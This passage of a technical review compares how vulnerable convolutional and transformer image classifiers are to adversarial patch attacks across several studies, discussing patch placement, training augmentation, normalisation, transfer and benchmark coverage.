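The order is very different under the frame attack, where ConvNeXt-T came last. The frame contains 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the image, about seven times as many as the attack patch. It doesn't fill a whole token in any of the models. On a 4-pixel grid it covers half of each cell along the edge (three quarters in the corners), compared with an eighth of each edge cell on DeiT's 16-pixel grid. That might explain why ConvNeXt-T did worst and DeiT-S best, but XCiT-S, which also has 16-pixel tokens, was less than one point ahead of the modified ResNet-50.

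Training is at least as good an explanation. The two ResNet-50s with GELU have the same architecture, yet their results under the frame attack differ by 4.6 points, nearly as much as the 5.6 points by which ConvNeXt-T trails the better one. Under the attack patch, the two ResNets differ by 1.8 points.

### ConvNeXt V2 without adversarial training

In 2023, Joshi and colleagues included three sizes of ConvNeXt V2, a revised version of ConvNeXt, among the models they tested, all three without adversarial training. The attacker could change either one block of the image, chosen by its gradient, or scattered pixels covering the same share of the image. Robust accuracies are in per cent.

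| Model | No attack | One block | Scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2-Base | 86.7 | 64.5 | 44.8 |
| ConvNeXt V2-Large | 86.9 | 65.5 | 51.0 |
| ConvNeXt V2-Huge | 88.5 | 73.3 | 59.9 |
| ResNet-101-D | 82.1 | 54.5 | 33.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1 | 38.3 | 9.0 |

Joshi and colleagues used a 16×16-pixel block for every model except ConvNeXt V2-Huge, for which they used a 24×24 block because the model takes larger images. They don't give the image size. If it was 384×384, a common size for this model, the block covered 0.39% of the image, compared with 0.51% for a 16×16 block at 224×224. Some of the Huge model's lead over the other two could then be because the block covered less of the image.

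The 26-point gap between ConvNeXt V2-Base and ResNet-50 can't be attributed to the architecture either. ConvNeXt V2 is pretrained to reconstruct masked parts of images, and Joshi and colleagues suggest that such pretraining makes a model depend less on any one part of the image. V2 also added a layer that rescales each channel according to its strength over the whole image, so an attack patch has some influence on every position from the first block on.

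Swin-Base and Swin-Large still classified 73% of images correctly against the block, about eight points more than ConvNeXt V2 at the same sizes. Neither family was consistently ahead against scattered pixels. If content-dependent attention were the reason networks are easy to fool with an attack patch, ConvNeXt V2 should have done better than Swin here, particularly if masked pretraining also helps. However, the attack was weak, and a stronger optimiser might change the ranking.

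### ConvNeXt and Swin in otherwise identical systems

Two studies of other tasks come closer to a controlled comparison because they put ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T into otherwise identical systems. Mattei, Scherer and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Tiny Transformer-based Computer Vision Models*, built a person detector around each network's published weights and optimised an attack patch on each detector for 120,000 steps. Each detector's own patch cut its average precision, a score out of 100 for how well a detector finds people, from 50.3 to 12.8 with Swin-T and from 51.4 to 6.7 with ConvNeXt-T.

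The abstract gives a score of 15.2 for ConvNeXt-T, which would make it more robust than Swin-T, but the paper's table shows that 15.2 is its score under the patch made for Swin-T. Random patches of the same size lowered the two models' scores to 36.4 and 34.8, so covering part of a person explains some of the damage but little of the difference between the models.

ConvNeXt-T was also the easier target in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, where Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) attacked models that label every pixel of an aerial image. The patch was a simulated two-metre decal on a vehicle's roof, limited to printable colours, and the attack succeeded if the model no longer outlined the vehicle correctly. They subtracted the success rate of an unoptimised decal of the same size from each attack's success rate.

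The first attack had a net success rate of 0.2% on Swin-T and 11.5% on ConvNeXt-T. The rate on Swin-T was low because the attack failed to converge, with the loss getting worse during optimisation. The original loss used the model's probability p that a pixel belongs to a vehicle, and its gradient contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model is confident. For a typical vehicle pixel outside the decal, this factor was about 0.001 on ConvNeXt-T and 0.0003 on Swin-T. Shrestha and colleagues switched to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which avoids the problem, and also changed how the optimiser chooses colours. Net success then rose to 5.6% on Swin-T and 15.2% on ConvNeXt-T.

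Their claim that the comparison isolates the effect of windowed attention goes too far, because the two networks also differ in other ways. The comparison also rests on only one optimisation run per model and three test vehicles. But both studies found the same order, and in both, the attack patch made for Swin-T worked better on ConvNeXt-T than the patch made for ConvNeXt-T did on Swin-T. In the aerial test, the decal made for Swin-T was slightly more successful on ConvNeXt-T (6.0%) than on Swin-T.

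## Comparisons across many architectures

Most of the comparisons so far involve only a few models. Studies with more models contradict one another about how the architectures rank. ResNet-50 is harder to fool than a plain transformer in some of them and much easier in others. These disagreements have more to do with how the attacker chose the patch's position, how each model was trained, and which model the patch was made for than with the number of models.

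### ResNet-50 under three attacks

Gu and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues, and Croce and Hein all attacked a normally trained ResNet-50 with a single 16×16 patch, using the model's own gradients. Gu and colleagues report a fooling rate and the other two papers report robust accuracy, so the table gives all three results as the percentage of initially correct answers that stayed correct under attack.

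| Study | Position of the attack patch | ResNet-50 | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | average over 196 aligned cells | 69 | 38 |
| Joshi and colleagues | block with the largest gradient | 48 | 53 |
| Croce and Hein | best of 365 positions | under 2 | 0 |

The three ResNets have the same architecture but different weights, and the DeiT that Joshi and colleagues tested is a distilled version, trained partly on another network's outputs. Even so, differences in weights are unlikely to explain a drop from 69% to under 2%.

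The rates that Gu and colleagues report are averages over aligned positions. Each rate is based on 19,600 images, which are probably 100 images at each of the 196 positions, because the position maps give a whole percentage for every cell. If they used the same 100 photographs at every position, each rate has a standard error of up to about five percentage points, which is larger than 19,600 different photographs would give. An error of that size is much too small to explain the 31-point gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-small.

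Croce and Hein came close to measuring the worst case. They didn't get there by optimising longer at each position, since they spent at most 500 steps on any one position and Gu and colleagues spent 10,000. They had a better optimiser and, above all, many more chances. If an attack patch fails at one position 69.4% of the time, and success at different positions were independent, the probability of failing at k positions would be

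0.694ᵏ

which is already below 2% at k = 11. Real positions are not independent, because some photographs are easy to attack anywhere and others are hard to attack anywhere. But Croce and Hein had 365 positions to choose from.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* isolates the effect of position by moving a finished attack patch without changing its pixels. Its dataset, PatchMap, records a ResNet-50's predictions with the same patch in many different places. A 50×50 patch made to produce the label "plate" fooled the network on 39% of images at random positions, and at least one position worked on 84% of images. If success at each position were independent, about four random tries would have reached 84%, so trying thousands of positions helped the attacker much less than independence would predict. Re-optimising the patch at each position, as Croce and Hein did, probably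 makes the outcomes at different positions less alike.

Joshi and colleagues fall between the other two studies because they guessed the weakest position before any optimisation, by picking the block with the largest gradient on the clean image. A good guess should help more against a ResNet than against a DeiT, because in the maps by Gu and colleagues the fooling rate ranges from 9% to 48% across positions on ResNet-50 and from 42% to 78% on DeiT-small. This may be one reason ResNet-50 did worse than DeiT in the study by Joshi and colleagues, although the two models' training also differed.

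### A different order for each placement rule

Kazoom and colleagues tested six models with the patch placed in the centre, at random, or over the region that Grad-CAM ranked as most important for the target class. They computed the Grad-CAM map on a separate ResNet-50. The success rates below are percentages for 32×32 patches.

| Model | Centre | Random | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5 | 29.5 | 99.7 |
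| ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 97.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 96.7 | 2.7 | 98.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | 98.0 | 22.3 | 33.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 65.9 | 22.3 | 95.4 |
| Swin-B | 67.8 | 6.7 | 99.3 |

The models rank very differently depending on where the patch is placed, so a single placement test can't establish a general ranking. ViT-B/32 is the easiest model to fool with a patch in the centre and by far the hardest when the patch is placed using Grad-CAM. ViT-B/16 is the hardest to fool at random positions but the second easiest in the centre.

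Token alignment might explain part of the result for ViT-B/32. A central 32×32 patch starts at pixel 96, which is a multiple of 32, so it exactly fills one token. At most other positions, the tokens it overlaps would also contain parts of the photograph. The individual numbers are unreliable. Besides the inconsistencies described earlier, ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/16 have identical results on both of the paper's success measures when the patch is placed randomly, which looks like a copying error. The paper also calls the attack black-box, meaning that the attacker can't see inside the model, yet the attack trains its patch generator on the attacked model's class probabilities.

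### Augmentation can reverse the ranking

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, argued that earlier comparisons had mixed up the effects of architecture and training. They trained a ResNet-50 and a DeiT-S for 100 epochs each, and the two models reached almost the same accuracy on clean images (76.9% and 76.8%). They then attacked both with Texture Patch Attack, which covers parts of the image with textures from a prepared collection. The attacker could use four patches, covering at most 10% of the image, and any wrong label counted as a success. Under this attack, DeiT-S was 47.7% accurate and ResNet-50 was 19.7% accurate.

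But the two models were trained on differently processed images. DeiT-S was trained with three augmentations, which alter the images to prevent overfitting. RandAugment applies random distortions, MixUp blends two whole images, and CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label between the two classes in proportion to the area each image occupies. Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three. The accuracies are in per cent.

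| Model and augmentation | No attack | Texture patches |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| ResNet-50, MixUp | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50, CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and MixUp | 75.7 | 31.7 |
| ResNet-50, RandAugment and CutMix | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| ResNet-50, MixUp and CutMix | 77.1 | 39.8 |
| ResNet-50, all three | 76.4 | 48.6 |
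| DeiT-S, all three | 76.8 | 47.7 |

With the same three augmentations, the 28-point gap disappears. With the best two, ResNet-50 leads by almost five points, and it stays ahead when the attacker uses ten patches instead of four (34.5% against 28.9%). Clean accuracy does not reveal these differences. It varies by less than two points across the eight ResNets, while accuracy under attack varies by 33 points.

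CutMix alone accounts for most of the improvement. It trains the network on images with a rectangle pasted in from another image, which resemble images under a patch attack. MixUp helps on its own but hurts when added to CutMix, perhaps because each image then gets only one of the two treatments, so the network sees fewer pasted rectangles.

Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust than CNNs against patches. Their experiment supports this for texture patches, with two reservations. They still used different optimisers, training ResNet-50 with stochastic gradient descent and DeiT-S with AdamW. They also tried eight augmentation recipes on ResNet-50 but only one on DeiT-S, so the fair comparison is between the two models trained with all three augmentations, which are nearly equally robust.

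Gu and colleagues matched the training even more closely and still found DeiT-small about twice as easy to fool as ResNet-50. The results probably differ because the attacks differ. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind Texture Patch Attack as a black-box search that uses reinforcement learning to choose textures and positions. Without gradients, the search has no direct way to find pixel values that draw a transformer's attention. Gradient-free search was also much weaker than gradient attacks in the corner tests on DeiT-B. Two equally trained models can therefore look equally robust under texture patches but differ under an attack that optimises pixel values.

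### Normalisation and pretraining

A network's normalisation layers can affect its vulnerability to patches as much as its augmentation does. Weight standardisation and group normalisation together roughly doubled a ResNet-18's fooling rate on CIFAR-10. According to the supplement to *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch-wise Perturbations?*, weight standardisation alone added about 15 percentage points, group normalisation alone about 17, and the two together 35. Enlarging the input from 32 to 48 or 64 pixels a side changed the rate by at most about six points.

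The combined increase of 35 points is larger than the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-small on ImageNet. Those two models shared a training recipe, but ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation and DeiT uses layer normalisation, which could explain some of the gap. Normalisation probably isn't the main cause, because MLP-Mixer also uses layer normalisation and had nearly the same fooling rate as ResNet-50.

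Comparing BEiT with the plain ViT varies the pretraining while keeping the design similar. Like ConvNeXt V2, BEiT is pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images. Joshi and colleagues expect this to help against adversarial patches, but their results only partly support it.

| Model | No attack | One 16×16 block | 256 scattered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT-Base | 84.7 | 54.5 | 29.3 |
| BEiTv2-Base | 86.3 | 52.1 | 45.2 |
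| ViT | 85.0 | 59.5 | 25.4 |
| DeiT3-Base | 83.6 | 44.9 | 12.5 |
| BEiT-Large | 87.3 | 67.6 | 42.6 |
| BEiTv2-Large | 88.3 | 61.2 | 52.0 |
| DeiT3-Large | 84.6 | 55.3 | 8.6 |

BEiT-Base, DeiT3-Base and ViT all have 16-pixel tokens, but only BEiT-Base has masked pretraining. It resists the block better than DeiT3-Base but worse than ViT. Those two are about 15 points apart, so whether masked pretraining seems to help depends on which one BEiT-Base is compared with. The evidence that it helps is stronger for scattered pixels, where every BEiT in the table did better than every ViT and DeiT3.

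Joshi and colleagues write that BEiT is more robust than CNNs when the attacker controls only a few tokens. With one attacked block, however, BEiT-Base only matches ResNet-101-D (54.5%) and is about ten points behind ConvNeXt V2-Base. CLIP was vulnerable even to a single attacked block. Fine-tuning made it more robust to attacks on a few blocks, but its accuracy still fell almost to zero when the attacker controlled more than four.

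### Attack patches made for another model

Transformers look safest in studies that reuse patches made for other networks. Pintor and colleagues built ImageNet-Patch, a set of ten such patches, so that researchers could test a classifier without optimising a new attack. Each patch measures 50×50 pixels, or 5% of the image, and targets one class, such as "banana" or "cellular phone". They optimised each patch on 20 images for 5,000 epochs, with random rotations of up to 22.5 degrees and random shifts of up to 68 pixels from the centre.

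The objective adds up the loss over three models:

minimise over δ: E[Σₘ Σⱼ L(xⱼ ⊕ Aδ, target; model m)]

where δ is the attack patch, A is a random rotation and shift, ⊕ pastes the result into photograph xⱼ, and m runs over AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. All three are convolutional, and no transformer contributed any gradients.

*The Unseen Adversaries* applied these patches to ten classifiers in 2026. The last column of the table gives the share of images that the model classified as the patch's target class. The column before it is calculated from the two accuracies. All figures are percentages.

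| Model | Used to make the patches | No attack | With patch | Accuracy lost, relative to no attack | Target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | yes | 64.6 | 8.4 | 87 | 26.3 |
| SqueezeNet | yes | 66.6 | 10.5 | 84 | 58.0 |
| ResNet-18 | yes | 76.1 | 29.8 | 61 | 46.1 |
| Xception | no | 74.9 | 38.9 | 48 | 8.3 |
| VGG-16 | no | 78.3 | 46.5 | 41 | 11.7 |
| GoogLeNet | no | 76.5 | 47.4 | 38 | 10.9 |
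| MobileNet-V2 | no | 78.1 | 51.6 | 34 | 4.5 |
| ResNet-50 | no | 82.7 | 60.9 | 26 | 7.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | no | 85.1 | 82.7 | 3 | 0.7 |
| Swin-Tiny | no | 85.7 | 83.7 | 2 | 0.7 |

The last column, which the 2026 paper calls the attack success rate, evidently measures how often the model gave the target class, which is how Pintor and colleagues define success. It can't measure how often the patches fooled the model into any wrong answer, because ResNet-50 lost 22 points of accuracy and its rate is only 7%. The choice of measure affects the ranking, because MobileNet-V2 gave the target class less often than ResNet-50 but lost a larger share of its accuracy.

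The patches barely affected the two transformers by either measure. This shows that patches made on three older CNNs transfer poorly to these transformers, but it is little evidence of how well they would resist a patch made for them. In the corner test by Lovisotto and colleagues, a ViT-B kept only 0.1% accuracy under a white-box patch with about a tenth of the area.

Patches also transfer poorly between CNNs. The three source models predicted the target class on 26 to 58% of images, and the five other CNNs did so on 4 to 12%. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found a similar result for models that label every pixel of a street scene. A patch made for the convolutional PIDNet-L lowered that network's score from 0.90 to 0.79 but had practically no effect on the other models, convolutional or transformer.

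The single-image patches by Gu and colleagues are an extreme case. A 16×16 patch succeeded on at most 2.2% of images when tested on a model it was not made for. Success rates were higher with 112×112 patches but seem to depend only on the tested model. About 5% of attacks succeeded on DeiT-small and about 12% on DeiT-tiny, whether the patch was made for a ResNet or for the other DeiT. At that size, a patch made for a different model apparently has little effect beyond hiding a quarter of the image.

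*The Unseen Adversaries* attributes the transformers' resilience to global attention. Swin-Tiny is evidence against this explanation, because it did as well as ViT-B/16 while limiting attention to local windows in most of its layers. Clean accuracy doesn't explain the results either. ViT-B/16 is only 2.4 points ahead of ResNet-50 on clean images but 22 points ahead under attack, although Pintor and colleagues found that clean accuracy predicts accuracy under their own patches fairly well.

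Training data may explain more. Pintor and colleagues tested two convolutional networks that Yalniz and colleagues trained on about a billion extra images. Under the same patches, these lost only 8% and 11% of their accuracy, much closer to the transformers than to the ResNet-50 in the table. A third model trained on extra data lost 31%, so more data is not always enough. The 2026 paper doesn't report how its ten models were trained.

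The paper also added noise to the patched images. With impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, accuracy fell to 12.5% on ResNet-50, 62.8% on ViT-B/16 and 66.1% on Swin-Tiny. These figures combine the effects of the noise and the patch, because the paper gives no accuracy for noise alone. The share of images classified as the target class is more informative, because noise alone should rarely produce that label. With impulse noise, this share rose from 7.0% to 30.3% on ResNet-50 and from 0.7% to 5.7% on ViT-B/16. On Swin-Tiny, it reached 10.8% with shot noise, which imitates a camera in poor light. Noise can therefore make transferred patches more effective on transformers, though they remain much less effective than on ResNet-50.

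### The studies side by side

The table lists the main comparisons of normally trained classifiers. "Own gradients" means the attacker optimised a patch on each tested model. The last column starts with the model hardest to fool.

| Study | Models | Same training | Attacker's knowledge | Position | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | DeiT, ResNet, Swin and others | yes | own gradients | average over aligned cells | ResNet-50 and Swin, DeiT-small |
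| Bai and colleagues | ResNet-50, DeiT-S | except the optimiser | no gradients | chosen by search | about equal |
| Fu and colleagues | ResNet, DeiT | no | own gradients | cell chosen by attention or gradient | ResNet-50, DeiT-S |
| Lovisotto and colleagues | ResNet-50, DeiT-B, ViT-B | no | own gradients | fixed corner or centre | ResNet-50, DeiT-B |
| Croce and Hein | XCiT-S, ResNet-50, DeiT-S | no | own gradients | best of 365 | XCiT-S, ResNet-50, DeiT-S, all under 5% |
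| Joshi and colleagues | 23 models | no | own gradients | block with the largest gradient | Swin, ConvNeXt V2, ViT, ResNet-50 |
| Shao | ViT-B/16, ViT-L/16, Swin-B | unclear | own gradients | random | ViT-L/16, ViT-B/16, Swin-B |
| Kazoom and colleagues | six models | no | own class probabilities | three rules | depends on the rule |
| Pintor and colleagues | 127 models | no | patches from three CNNs | random, away from the edges | mostly models with extra training data first |
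| *The Unseen Adversaries* | ten models | no | patches from three CNNs | not stated | Swin-Tiny and ViT-B/16, ResNet-50, older CNNs |

Only Gu and colleagues combined fully matched training with attacks that used each model's own gradients, but they did not let the attacker search for the weakest position on each image. Croce and Hein allowed that search, but they used published weights, and their attack left so few correct answers that the ranking of the models means little. A smaller patch or a stricter limit on the number of steps would have made larger differences between the models possible.

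### What the benchmarks cover

None of the large public benchmarks seems to fill this gap. RobustBench, the best-known leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks models by accuracy under whole-image noise and ordinary corruptions. Pintor and colleagues used the same 5,000 test images as RobustBench and suggested in 2022 that their patches could be added to it, but it still appears to have no ranking for patch attacks. RobustART and ARES-Bench, two other broad comparisons of architectures, also seem to mainly cover whole-image noise and natural changes to images.

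Liu, Tang and colleagues made the broadest comparison with matched training settings in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2023). They trained 20 architectures against ℓ∞ noise on two small datasets and tested them with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 noise. The study includes Swin and several transformers with convolutions, but not ConvNeXt or patch attacks.

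Liu, Tang and colleagues' rankings of 20 architectures depend on the attack even without patches. On CIFAR-10, ResNet had 54.2% accuracy under ℓ∞ noise and ViT had 46.0%, but under ℓ1 noise ViT led by 39.3% to 15.9%. They credit attention for the transformers' better results against unfamiliar noise. But when each image faced the worst of the attacks, MLP-Mixer and PoolFormer, which have no self-attention, both had 27.4% accuracy, close to ViT's 29.2% and above Swin's 25.0%. Adding convolutions had no consistent effect either. CoAtNet and CvT both combine convolutions with attention, but CoAtNet came second at 32.2% and CvT came last at 8.8%.

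ImageNet-Patch is the most widely applicable benchmark for patches. Its main limitation is that its results are approximate, and Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that attacking each model directly would be more accurate. The patch positions it uses may also favour transformers. It shifts patches by at most 68 pixels, so an unrotated patch stays at least 19 pixels from the image's edge and never reaches the corners, where ResNets are much harder to fool than in the centre.

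PatchMap places the same ten patches, at three sizes, at positions two pixels apart. Its first version covers only one network, a ResNet-50. The accompanying paper tests four more networks, all convolutional, with a few placement rules. One of these networks is the ResNet-18 on which the patches were optimised, and as expected, it was the easiest of the five to fool with the 50×50 "plate" patch.

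The description of PatchMap contains two errors of scale. The paper says a 10×10 patch covers barely 2% of the image, but the correct figure is

(10×10) / (224×224) = 100 / 50,176 ≈ 0.2%

The first version of the benchmark also probably covers only a small part of the intended combinations. Testing 50,000 images with ten patches, three sizes and 12,544 positions would take about 19 billion predictions, but the paper reports 110 million, or 0.6% of that. It reports discarding positions where the patch would extend beyond the image, but that would remove only about a fifth of them.

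The results for the smallest patches also need a control. A 10×10 "plate" patch changed the network's answer at one or more positions on 69% of images. With thousands of positions to try, a plain grey square might also change many answers, particularly on images where the network was already unsure. PatchMap doesn't report how often a grey square changes the answer.

A second version with 6.5 billion predictions is supposed to add ViT and ConvNeXt. Moving the patch in steps of two pixels would cover 64 of the 256 possible offsets on a 16-pixel token grid, enough to show whether a patch's success varies with its offset. But unless the new version also includes new patches, it will map where patches made for old CNNs work on a ViT, and those patches may have too little effect there to reveal a pattern.
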